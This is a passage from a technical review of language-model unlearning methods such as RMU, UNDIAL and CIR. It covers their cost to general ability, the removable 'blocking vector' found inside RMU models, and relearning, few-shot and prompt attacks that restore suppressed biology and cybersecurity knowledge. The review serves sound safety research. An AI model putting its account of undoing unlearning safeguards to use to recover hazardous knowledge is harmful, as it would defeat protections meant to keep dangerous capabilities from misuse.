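If a model writes fluently about most subjects but produces gibberish about one, its output reveals which subject its developers tried to remove. Anyone who can query the model could find that subject by asking about a list of topics. This may not matter much for hazardous knowledge, since developers often announce what they have removed, but it matters more for deletion requests. If a model answers normally about unknown or invented people but produces gibberish when asked about one named person, that suggests the person's data was in the training set and that someone asked for its removal.

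A model retrained without the forgotten data would treat a forgotten person's name like any other name absent from its training data, and would usually either refuse to answer or make something up. Developers can check whether an unlearned model behaves the same way by asking it the same questions about forgotten people and invented ones, and scoring both sets of answers for fluency. Dorna and colleagues use a classifier trained to recognise gibberish, which would still pass a fluent fabrication.

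### Why the cost to MMLU varies so much

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one point in the original experiments. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published two years later, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than twelve points when the task was to forget cybersecurity, and by almost twenty when the task was to forget biology. The Llama models forgot roughly as much as Zephyr-7B, so stronger forgetting does not explain the larger drops.

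| RMU run | Model | Retain set | WMDP after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Wikitext | 31.2 biology, 28.2 cybersecurity | 58.1, 57.1 |
| *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* | Zephyr-7B | Wikitext | 28.2 average | 58.4, 56.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Same field as forget set | 44.8 average | 58.5, 51.9 |
| Dang and colleagues (Adaptive RMU) | Llama-3-8B | Wikitext | 29.3 biology | 62.0, 60.0 |
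| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Llama-3.1-8B | Web text matched by field | 28.7 cybersecurity | 65.1, 52.8 |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Llama-3.1-8B | Web text matched by field | 26.7 biology | 65.1, 45.5 |

The model is unlikely to be the main cause. Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, lost only two points with Adaptive RMU. Atil and colleagues ran RMU on Llama-3.1-8B and found almost no effect on a score that combines WMDP and MMLU. The same model has therefore either hardly changed or lost twenty points, depending on how researchers applied the method.

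The retain set is a more plausible cause. Wikipedia articles cover many of the subjects in MMLU, so preserving the model's activations on them protects much of what the test measures. Web text about computing does much less to protect knowledge of history or law. In the later study, the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text rose by 21% after it forgot cybersecurity and by 30% after it forgot biology. Training in the earlier runs had directly penalized changes on such text. The result from Chen and colleagues, who used a retain set from the same field, also supports this explanation.

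The damage can sometimes be avoided without changing the retain set. The later study also combined RMU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes the most widely shared directions from each gradient before the weights change. With CIR, the model forgot cybersecurity just as well, scoring 28.0%, and kept an MMLU score of 64.1%. When it forgot biology, it kept an MMLU score of 63.7%. This suggests that much of the damage came from updates broader than the forgetting required. CIR made almost no difference when the model had to forget the dates of twentieth-century events, where MMLU fell to 57.1% with CIR and 56.8% without it.

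A large retain weight also limits broad updates, and Li and colleagues chose theirs after a long search on each model. Differences in tuning could therefore account for much of the gap. Running RMU on Llama-3.1-8B with Wikitext and a full search over the retain weight would separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, developers should treat the one-point drop as the result of careful tuning on particular models and expect a first attempt on a new model to do more damage.

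## What RMU changes inside the model

Several researchers have looked at the activations of unlearned models to find out whether RMU damages the weights that store the knowledge or only stops the model from using them, because a low WMDP score could result from either.

### A vector added to hazardous prompts

Arditi and Chughtai published the best-known of these analyses in 2024 as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note based on a few days' work. They compared the activations of the original Zephyr-7B and the published Zephyr RMU model on hazardous prompts. The activations diverged sharply at the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its loss, and the unlearned model's activations had clearly larger norms there.

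Most of the difference between the original and unlearned models was a large vector that hardly varied between hazardous prompts on the same subject. There was one vector for biology and another for cybersecurity. The unlearned model adds this vector to the residual stream on hazardous text and adds almost nothing on other text. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector remains in later layers unless one of them cancels it.

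The later layers probably fail because each attention or feed-forward block first rescales the vector it receives from the residual stream to a standard length. If an activation has length 2 and RMU adds a perpendicular vector of length 6.5, the sum has length 6.8, so after rescaling, the part that depends on the text is only 29% of its usual size. The rest is the same for every hazardous prompt, and the later layers never received anything like it in their original training.

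In a master's thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang (2025) found that noise added at layer 7 of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B had only a minimal effect at layer 8. A large constant vector would explain this, because it makes any other change to the activation small by comparison. It would also make the differences between prompts relatively small.

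### How much accuracy the vector hides

Arditi and Chughtai also tested the unlearned model after removing that one component from its activations. The model mostly stopped producing gibberish and recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP biology and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. Applying these shares to the scores that Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B would give an accuracy of about 54% on biology, compared with 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after it, and about 35% on cybersecurity.

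A fixed vector cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the recovered accuracy must come from knowledge that the unlearned model still had.

The result also shows that RMU had not collapsed the activations onto a single point. If it had, removing a constant would have left the later layers with no way to distinguish one question from another. *Forget What Comes Next* proves that activations reveal little about the next token when RMU's loss, computed at the final layer, is small enough. But the bound grows in proportion to the mean squared distance from the target, so it guarantees little for a model that stops well short of the target, as Zephyr RMU evidently did.

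Removing the vector did not make all of the knowledge accessible again. Arditi and Chughtai asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug. The original model gave one, while the unlearned model produced little more than the word "The" and blank lines. With the vector removed, the unlearned model produced a clear sentence, but it stated that no such mutation was known.

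Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works through a shallow mechanism, the added blocking vector, and a deeper one that keeps knowledge inaccessible after the vector is removed. They guess that the deeper mechanism lies in the feed-forward neurons. A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the residual stream. The published RMU code changes only the output weights. A neuron that used to fire on virology text and add something useful would therefore still fire, but would now add part of the blocking vector instead. Removing the vector would not restore the neuron's old contribution. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

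### Later tests of the same account

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, examined the same Zephyr model and found that its three edited layers jointly produce the blocking. When they put any one of these layers into the original model, that model's biology score stayed between 64% and 66%. Putting in all three lowered the score to 30%.

Sharma and Trivedi also fed the original model's activations into the unlearned model just below the last of the three edited layers. The unlearned model then answered about as well as the original, even though that edited layer still ran. This confirms that the later layers, which RMU does not train, still work. It is poor evidence that the unlearned model retains the answers, because the original model's activations might already contain them. To check, they repeated the experiment but gave the original model the same questions with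 the options in a different order. The unlearned model picked the letter that was right for the reordered question 64% of the time and the letter that was right for its own question only 12% of the time, so the answers had come from the original model.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by using a fixed correction derived from the unlearned model alone. This raised the model's biology score from 31% to 49%, recovering about half of what it had lost. Its MMLU score hardly changed, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. So the unlearned model retains some of the knowledge, though this correction recovered less of it than Arditi and Chughtai's comparison with the original model did.

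The account also holds for a different model. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, applies Arditi and Chughtai's analysis to an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU had lowered the model's biology accuracy from 73.2% to 28.0%. Removing the vector raised it to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the loss. Removing control directions had no significant effect.

The author then read the model's explanations for a small sample of the answers that had become correct. Only 40% of these explanations supported the chosen answer, while 37% contradicted it or made no sense. For a variant of RMU, 47% supported the answer. Some of this incoherence was already present, since only 63% of the explanations were sound even for questions that the RMU model had answered correctly throughout. Still, multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge the vector masks.

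The post also tests whether the model is simply refusing to answer. Suppressing refusal in the RMU variant cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 98% to zero, but its biology score did not rise, and the data rule out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In that model at least, the blocking is separate from refusal. The author could not run a clean version of the test on the standard RMU model.

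### Splitting the lost accuracy in two

The most detailed breakdown comes from an undergraduate thesis on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, a blog post based on the thesis, divides the accuracy lost to RMU into a part carried by the blocking vector and a remainder:

$$\text{total drop} = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{RMU}}$$

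$$\text{part carried by the vector} = A_{\text{without vector}} - A_{\text{RMU}}$$

$$\text{remainder} = \text{total drop} - \text{part carried by the vector}$$

Here A is accuracy, and "without vector" means the RMU model with the vector's direction taken out of its activations. The thesis measures one vector for biology and one for cybersecurity, and averages them to get a shared one:

| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
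|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.76 | 34.93 | 49.73 |
| RMU | 25.61 | 26.77 | 43.35 |
| RMU without the shared vector | 50.59 | 32.16 | 47.34 |
| RMU without the biology vector | 50.43 | 29.49 | 47.32 |
| RMU without the cybersecurity vector | 48.39 | 33.82 | 47.14 |
| RMU without a random direction | 25.22 | 26.67 | 43.71 |

For biology, accuracy drops by 58.76 − 25.61 = 33.15 points in total. The shared vector accounts for 50.59 − 25.61 = 24.98 of these points, or 75.4%, leaving a remainder of 8.17. For cybersecurity, the vector accounts for 5.39 of the 8.16 points lost, or 66.1%, leaving 2.77. The thesis gives the shares as 74.2% and 65.8%, slightly lower than the shares calculated from its own accuracies.

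The biology figure is close to the 71% for Zephyr-7B. The cybersecurity figure is much less certain because the original Gemma model was only ten points above chance, and the whole drop is about 162 of the 1,987 questions. The share also depends heavily on which vector is removed, at 33% for the biology vector and 86% for the cybersecurity vector.

The MMLU results follow the same pattern. RMU lowered the model's score by 6.38 points, and removing the shared vector restored 3.99 of them. Much of the damage to general knowledge in this model therefore seems to come from this blocking vector appearing on questions where it doesn't belong.

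Removing a random direction recovered almost nothing, which shows that the effect is specific to the blocking vector. But this control is easy to pass. Gemma's activations have more than two thousand entries, so a random direction usually carries only a tiny part of an activation, and removing it changes very little. The Llama experiment is more convincing on this point because it also used a control direction built the same way as the real one.

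The thesis counts the remainder as "deep unlearning", a genuine and diffuse change to the weights, but the subtraction does not establish that. One average vector may fit some questions badly, and the blocking may occupy several directions, as duahaulaplanh acknowledges. Removing a direction can also remove something useful that the original model kept there. Each of these would enlarge the remainder without any loss of knowledge, so the remainder is better read as a rough upper limit on deep unlearning. The same applies to the 71% and 45% for Zephyr-7B.

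### What the vector is built from

To add a vector to its activations on hazardous text but not on other text, the model has to distinguish the two. The thesis investigates how it does this by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of features, chosen from thousands. Each feature has a description based on the text that activates it most.

The analysis traces the blocking vector back to the features that contribute most to it in layer 5, a few layers earlier. In the original model, the features with the strongest influence on that direction concerned topics unrelated to biology, such as memory management in C++ and statistical terms. In the RMU model, they included "words related to infectious diseases" and "terms related to medical imaging". RMU had trained the model to build the blocking vector from features it already had for the subject it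 was supposed to forget.

This makes sense given how RMU trains. If a model already detects text about infectious disease, RMU can use that signal to trigger the added vector, which takes only a small change to the weights. The finding also fits Arditi and Chughtai's guess that neurons keep firing on the same text but produce different outputs, though it doesn't test what happened to the neurons' earlier contributions. It may also explain why a single virus name can spoil an RMU model's answer to an anatomy question, since the name could activate the same features.

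The evidence for the deeper mechanism is thinner. After the shared vector was removed, the leading features looked much like the original model's, except for a few biological ones, which the thesis interprets as an early sign of this mechanism. Also removing the strongest of these biological features, one for medical conditions and healthcare, raised the biology score by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, which could easily be chance. The cybersecurity score rose by 1.6 points, which is hard to attribute to a medical feature.

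All of this comes from one small model. The feature descriptions are only short summaries, and medical imaging is not an obvious part of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

### Why the two subjects' vectors look alike

The biology and cybersecurity vectors in Gemma had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. duahaulaplanh infers that the model learned a single mechanism for both subjects.

Most of that similarity would arise without any such mechanism. RMU draws the entries of u between 0 and 1, so two separate draws have a cosine of about 0.75. Each draw consists of a part that all draws share and a random remainder, which accounts for a quarter of the draw's squared length. A cosine of 0.8 therefore requires a cosine of only 0.2 between the remainders, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. The measured vectors also depend on where the activations started, as well as where RMU sent them. A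 model's activations on any two subjects have much in common, which can explain the small excess over 0.75. If the run used the same u for both subjects, a high cosine would be even less surprising.

The overlap also helps explain why removing the cybersecurity vector restored 69% of the lost biology accuracy. When two vectors are 41 degrees apart, removing the direction of one leaves the other with about two thirds of its length, so the blocking on both subjects gets weaker. Drawing the entries of u symmetrically around zero would be a better test of the shared-mechanism claim, because the two targets would then be almost perpendicular and any similarity between the measured vectors would have to come from the model itself.

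### Why linear probes found so little

These results seem to conflict with the original probing test, in which linear probes did only slightly better than chance after RMU. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated that test on Zephyr-7B in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They too found no meaningful information after RMU and counted RMU among the methods that remove knowledge robustly.

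Adding a constant vector to the activations cannot by itself hide an answer from a linear probe. Each of the probe's scores is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the vector shifts each score by a fixed amount, which the probe can learn to subtract. If the activations still contained the correct letter along with the constant vector, the probes should have found it.

The likely explanation is that the unlearned model never works out the answer. To arrive at "C", a model has to read the question, recall the relevant fact, compare the options and connect the right one to its letter. Much of this happens in the later layers. If the blocking vector disrupts those layers, no activation contains the letter, so a probe can't detect it. The weights that would have recalled the fact can still be intact, since RMU changes only three layers. When the vector is removed, the model can use those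 weights again and the answer reappears. The probe results and the analysis by Arditi and Chughtai can therefore both be right, since probes read only activations and the knowledge is stored in the weights.

What a probe finds also depends on what it is trained to predict. Sharma and Trivedi trained two kinds on the Zephyr models:

| Probe | Original model | RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the letter of the correct answer | 67% | 33% |
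| Judges whether each option is correct | 63% | 48% |

RMU removed 81% of the first probe's margin over chance (25%), but only 39% of the second's. The RMU model's activations apparently still carry a fair amount of information about whether an option is true, even though the model seldom arrives at the right letter. Part of the 48% may come from wording that gives an option away, which a probe could learn to detect without any information about biology. Even so, the gap between 33% and 48% means that a failed letter probe is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

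## Whether the forgetting survives further training

Removing RMU's blocking vector requires access to the model's weights and some skill in analysing activations. Someone with the weights can also train the model further and see whether the knowledge comes back. The simplest version of this experiment, retraining the model on the facts it should have forgotten, proves little, because if the model then answers correctly, the retraining may have taught it those facts again.

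### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They collect facts that give almost no information about one another and split them at random into two parts, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both parts. The tester then retrains the model on T alone and asks it about V.

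One of the datasets pairs random names with random birth years. Suppose T contains "Aidan Li was born in 1965" and V contains "Alla Nelles was born in 1936". Li's birth year gives no clue to Nelles's. If the model retrained on T picks the right years for the people in V much more often than guessing would, those years must have been in the weights all along, and retraining on similar questions made them accessible again.

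The standard behind the test is that unlearning removes a fact only if

$$I(U(\theta),\,Y) = 0$$

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure, Y for the answer to a question, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had fully unlearned the date would end up with weights that were not predictably different. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

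A high score on V shows that the knowledge survived, but the test can miss knowledge that is still there. For example, if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger checked how well the test finds hidden knowledge by building a model that they knew contained some. They taught invented birth years to the lower half of the layers, then unlearned some of the years by changing only the upper half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, and the test raised it to 83%.

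The hard part is ensuring that T contains no information about V. WMDP contains near-duplicates and groups of questions that test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. For the birth years, they also took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The test does not work for a skill such as programming, which cannot be divided into independent facts.

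### How much comes back

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Besides the birth years and the reduced WMDP, they used the dates of twentieth-century events and groups of MMLU subjects. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining}}$$

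Retraining the original model too is a useful control, since practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the published Zephyr RMU model.

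The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge an attack recovers. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge, or 81% of the original's margin above chance.

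The retain loss might have kept the knowledge in place, so Deeb and Roger weakened that loss in steps. Even when RMU had damaged the model enough to cut its accuracy on retained material to 25%, the model still scored well on the twentieth-century dates after retraining, so the stronger unlearning had not removed them.

The results differed for the invented birth years, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, close to what guessing would produce, but it was still high for RMU. Benchmarks such as TOFU also add their facts by fine-tuning, so they may make some methods look more resistant to retraining than they would be on knowledge from the original training. Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, and its results were sensitive to details of the data. In an earlier version,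 a few names appeared twice with different years, and retraining did recover the information.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applies the same test to Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy there is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. The share of the loss that came back is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{after retraining} - \text{after unlearning}}{\text{original} - \text{after unlearning}}$$

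For RMU on cybersecurity this is (54.6 − 28.7)/(57.6 − 28.7) = 25.9/28.9, or about 90%. The same calculation for the other runs gives:

| Forget set and method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, gradient ascent | 57.6 | 25.1 | 57.0 | 98% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, NPO | 57.6 | 23.9 | 57.1 | 99% |
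| WMDP biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% |
| WMDP biology, gradient ascent | 64.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 | 114% |
| WMDP biology, NPO | 64.0 | 25.9 | 66.7 | 107% |
| Twentieth-century dates, RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% |
| Twentieth-century dates, gradient ascent | 68.4 | 46.1 | 64.0 | 80% |
| Twentieth-century dates, NPO | 68.4 | 27.9 | 63.4 | 88% |

Two of the shares exceed 100%, so retraining raised those scores above the original model's. Some of the gain therefore came from practice and not from recovered knowledge, and the original model in this table had no such practice. If the original model would also have reached 69.0% on biology after retraining, RMU's share there would be 55% instead of 62%.

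RMU's biology result is the only one in the table that suggests a substantial loss of knowledge. It is based on about 29 questions, since only a fifth of the 144 biology questions are in V. That run also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost twenty points, and a model with that much damage might do worse on biology questions even if it retained the knowledge. Deeb and Roger's heavily damaged models still recovered their dates, so damage may not be the whole explanation. RMU could have removed some of the biology knowledge, but a developer would be unlikely to accept this much damage to the model.

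### The evidence on UNDIAL, RAd and RAb

Few researchers have tested whether UNDIAL's forgetting survives retraining. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested both UNDIAL and RMU with the same protocol, which resembles the split test but includes paraphrases of every question in the unlearning data. They stopped each unlearning run once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a small fixed amount, and tuned every method for the lowest score after retraining.

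Under that limit, neither method made the model forget much in the first place. On WMDP biology, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave each token of the correct answer an average probability of 16.0%. After RMU the figure was 15.9%, and after UNDIAL it was 14.0%. UNDIAL's reduction compounds across tokens, so a ten-token answer would be about a quarter as likely as it was in the original model.

Sondej and colleagues also had the retrained models write out their answers and measured the overlap with the correct ones. The overlap was 28.3% for the model that had never gone through unlearning, 27.9% for RMU and 25.7% for UNDIAL. UNDIAL did slightly better than RMU, but both were close to the model with no unlearning.

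These figures are weak evidence of how well deep forgetting would last, because there was so little forgetting to undo. The search for settings also left out RMU's retain weight, which Li and colleagues had tuned carefully for each model. But even when Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit to allow thirty times as much drift, every older method gave the correct answers a probability above 11% after retraining, compared with 16.8% for the original model.

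*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) covers RMU and UNDIAL in a supplementary experiment on successive unlearning requests. When the learning rate during unlearning was low, models treated with either method recovered much of the forgotten knowledge after relearning, and their activations had shifted only slightly. When the rate was up to ten times higher, the models recovered much less and their activations stayed far from their original values. UNDIAL avoided the near-total collapse of activations that gradient ascent caused at such settings.

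This suggests that UNDIAL can forget more durably if a developer applies it aggressively enough, though this may seriously damage knowledge the model should keep. When Vasilev and colleagues raised UNDIAL's learning rate tenfold on news articles, the model lost about half its score on the articles it was supposed to retain. No experiment has yet applied the split test to a model from which UNDIAL has clearly removed facts learned in the original training while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

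Dang and colleagues concede in *Beyond forgetting* that RAd and RAb, which move activations along a concept vector, may leave the knowledge in the model and do not withstand attempts to recover it. This is unsurprising for RAd, because its target, like LUNAR's, keeps the differences between hazardous texts.

### Why similar data brings the knowledge back

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes an explanation, based on the directions in which activations vary, for why training on one set of facts can restore another.

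Principal component analysis finds these directions from the activations for all the tokens in the forget set. The first direction, $v_1$, is the one along which the activations vary most. The second, $v_2$, is, of the directions at right angles to $v_1$, the one along which they vary most, and so on. The variance along $v_k$ is $\sigma_k^2$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few components account for most of the variance, and many minor ones account for the rest.

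Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and retrained models for the same token. Two ratios describe what happens along each direction:

$$\text{change ratio}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

The change ratio is the share of the total change that falls along $v_k$. The recovery ratio is the fraction of that change that retraining reverses. If unlearning moves an activation from 2 to 10 along some direction and retraining brings it back to 3, the recovery ratio is (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or about 88%.

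After gradient ascent, most of the change lay along the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but much less along the minor ones. The same pattern appeared with NPO and RMU, with different sizes of forget set, and when training changed only small added matrices.

According to the paper, the dominant components carry what many texts on a subject have in common, while the minor ones carry details of particular texts. Unlearning disturbs the common part and leaves the details mostly alone. This would explain the split test. Similar texts share the common part, so training on T also repairs it for V, and the model can use the details again.

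Two theorems back up the account. The first is that unlearning changes the activations most along the directions where they already varied most:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle^2\right] \propto \sigma_k^2 + O(\tau^2)$$

where τ² is a small noise term. The second is that retraining reverses the change faster along those same directions:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

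where $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant (unrelated to RMU's steering coefficient). Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3% along the second, and getting to 95% there would take a hundred times as many steps. The paper adds that minor components may resist even unlimited retraining on similar text, because different examples push them in different directions and the pushes cancel out.

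Both proofs assume that activations respond to weight changes along a straight line:

$$h_\theta(x) \approx h_o(x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and J(x) measures how sensitive the activation for text x is to each weight. This approximation is reasonable for small changes in the weights. The proofs also assume that $J(x)J(x')^\top$ is about the same multiple of the identity matrix for any two texts x and x′. Under that assumption, a training step on one text shifts the activations for every other text by the same vector. If the assumption held for harmless text too, no method could forget selectively, but RMU does so to some extent.

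The first theorem fits RMU especially badly. Its proof treats the target vector as a small random disturbance, but RMU's target is fixed and, in the early layers of Zephyr-7B, longer than the activations it replaces. The largest part of the change should then be a shift towards that vector, as it was in the published Zephyr model. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the pattern measured for RMU, but the pattern may still be right, since it is an average over all 32 layers and RMU usually edits only a few of them.

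Sondej and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining weight updates. In a model with 3 billion weights, they took the 400 leading components of the forget-set activations and measured the share of each update that fell within the top 50. An even spread would give 12.5%. The share was between 25% and 40% for UNDIAL, depending on the layer, and between 17% and 27% for a simulated retraining attack. Unlearning and retraining therefore disproportionately change the same directions, although this alone doesn't show that one undoes the other.

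They describe the top directions as "not forget-specific at all", but their own figures contradict this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten directions account for 19.3% of the variance on forget-set text and 4.5% on harmless biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400 the ratio is 1.4, so in relative terms the top directions separate the two kinds of text better than the lower ones do. Harmless text still varies a good deal along the top directions, so changing them can damage other abilities.

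The measurements are more persuasive than the theorems. The best evidence is that new methods designed to avoid the dominant directions produce forgetting that is harder to reverse.

### Training on harmless text

If retraining works by repairing what texts have in common, text without hazardous facts might be enough to bring the hazardous knowledge back. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for customer service could then restore that knowledge by accident.

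Sondej and colleagues found no such effect. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmless biology pages from the web or on Wikipedia articles. With NPO, the probability of the correct answers went from 13.7% to 14.2% after the biology pages and stayed at 13.7% after Wikipedia. The original model's probability rose from 16.0% to 16.6% on the same biology pages, so NPO's small rise does not indicate recovery. With the paper's own method, the probability was 2.0% before fine-tuning, 2.1% after the biology pages and 2.0% after Wikipedia.

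This evidence is weaker than it seems because NPO had lowered the probability by only 2.3 points, which left almost nothing to recover, and Sondej and colleagues designed the other method to resist retraining. They did not run this test on RMU or UNDIAL.

Other work, however, suggests that training on unrelated data can undo unlearning. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, cite earlier experiments in which a handful of unrelated examples restored supposedly removed abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites a study in which fine-tuning on harmless tasks unintentionally undid unlearning. Dang and colleagues also use ordinary Wikipedia text when they try to recover knowledge after RAd and RAb.

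Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "unrelated", which can mean other hazardous facts, harmless text from the same field, or text on any subject at all. If the dominant-component account is right, the effect should weaken as the text shares less with the forget set. The effect should also depend on how the method forgets. RMU appears to trigger its blocking vector from features the model already uses for the subject, and harmless biology text would activate many of those features. Training the model to predict such text would then teach it to drop the vector. This is only a prediction, but it is a reason not to extend the reassuring result to RMU.

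Until someone runs the harmless-text test on models that have clearly forgotten something, developers should assume that ordinary fine-tuning can restore the knowledge and should repeat the forgetting tests after each round.

### If the company unlearns last

Li and colleagues respond that a company serving a model through an API can run the unlearning last, after any fine-tuning by customers. If it does, resistance to retraining matters mainly for models with public weights.

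The argument is sound, and Deeb and Roger accept that making the knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. But the company then has to rely on the unlearned model withstanding prompts meant to extract that knowledge. An automated search for such prompts failed against RMU in early tests, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that later searches, adapted to unlearned models, succeeded much more often.

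Including a few solved questions in the prompt can also undo some of the forgetting. Sondej and colleagues compared accuracy on WMDP biology with and without such examples, none of which revealed the answers being tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the examples raised RMU's score from 20.5% to 29.4%, still well below the original model's 51.7%. They raised UNDIAL's from 13.2% to 51.0%, reversing almost all of its forgetting, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented recovery on this task. Random guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so 13.2% suggests that UNDIAL had mostly disrupted the way the model answered, and that the examples corrected this. The comparison on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, is not very informative because the original model scored only 10.2% without examples.

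If unlearning comes last, it also has to work on whatever model the customer has produced. The company must run it again on each fine-tuned copy and check each one for lost knowledge and for damage. RMU's runs are short, so the extra computing is manageable, but the right settings vary from model to model. RMU could also remove much of what a vaccine maker had added by fine-tuning a model on its own research. UNDIAL could remove too little, because it could easily miss hazardous facts that a customer had added in words different from those of the forget set.

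The reply works less well for deletion requests. Each time a company updates its model, the further training might bring deleted text back. To unlearn again after each update, the company has to keep the forget set, which here is the personal data it promised to erase. Hazardous knowledge doesn't raise this problem, since RMU's biology forget set consists of published papers.

The reply also depends on the weights staying private. If the company follows Li and colleagues' suggestion and keeps the original model for approved researchers, a thief might steal that model instead and not need to retrain anything.

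Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model further. On the split test, further training recovered between 62% and 90% of what RMU had suppressed in Llama-3.1-8B. Whoever does this needs some facts of the same kind to train on, but not the facts they want to recover.

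## Making the forgetting last

Most unlearning methods change activation directions that many texts share, and training on similar texts reverses the change. Several newer methods are therefore designed to make the model forget without changing these directions. Others simulate an attack during unlearning, or rebuild the weights so that less of the old knowledge remains.

### Removing shared directions from the update

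In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the weight change that would make Llama-3.2-1B less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This change had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the corresponding change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Its similarity to the change for the Paris fact in German was 0.54, and in Russian only 0.16. Unlearning a fact in English may therefore damage a related fact more than the same fact in another language.

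The cause lies in how training computes a weight change. Let a be the activation that enters a weight matrix, g the gradient of the loss on the matrix's output, and η the learning rate. A training step on one token changes the matrix W by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top$$

and so changes the output for any other input b by −η(a·b)g. Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0) for the French fact and (10, 0, 1) for the Spanish one, where the first entry stands for what all sentences about capitals share. The dot product of the French activation with itself is 101, and with the Spanish one it is 100. Unlearning the French fact thus changes the output for the Spanish fact 99% as much.

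If the program first removes the shared entry, it builds the update from (0, 1, 0). The dot products are then 1 and 0, so the Spanish fact is unaffected. Because the Spanish fact is undamaged, retraining on it should do little to restore the French one. However, the signal is weaker, so the learning rate has to be about a hundred times higher to change the French fact as much as before.

CIR does this for every feed-forward matrix it trains. On each pass through the forget set, the program saves the incoming activations and the output gradients, and afterwards computes the mean and principal components of both. On the next pass it removes the part of each activation along the mean direction $\hat m$ and then the parts along the leading components $v_i$:

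$$a' = a - (a\cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The method treats the gradients the same way and builds the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. Unlearning 112 biology facts took 251 seconds on one GPU, or 2.2 seconds per fact.

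### MLP Breaking

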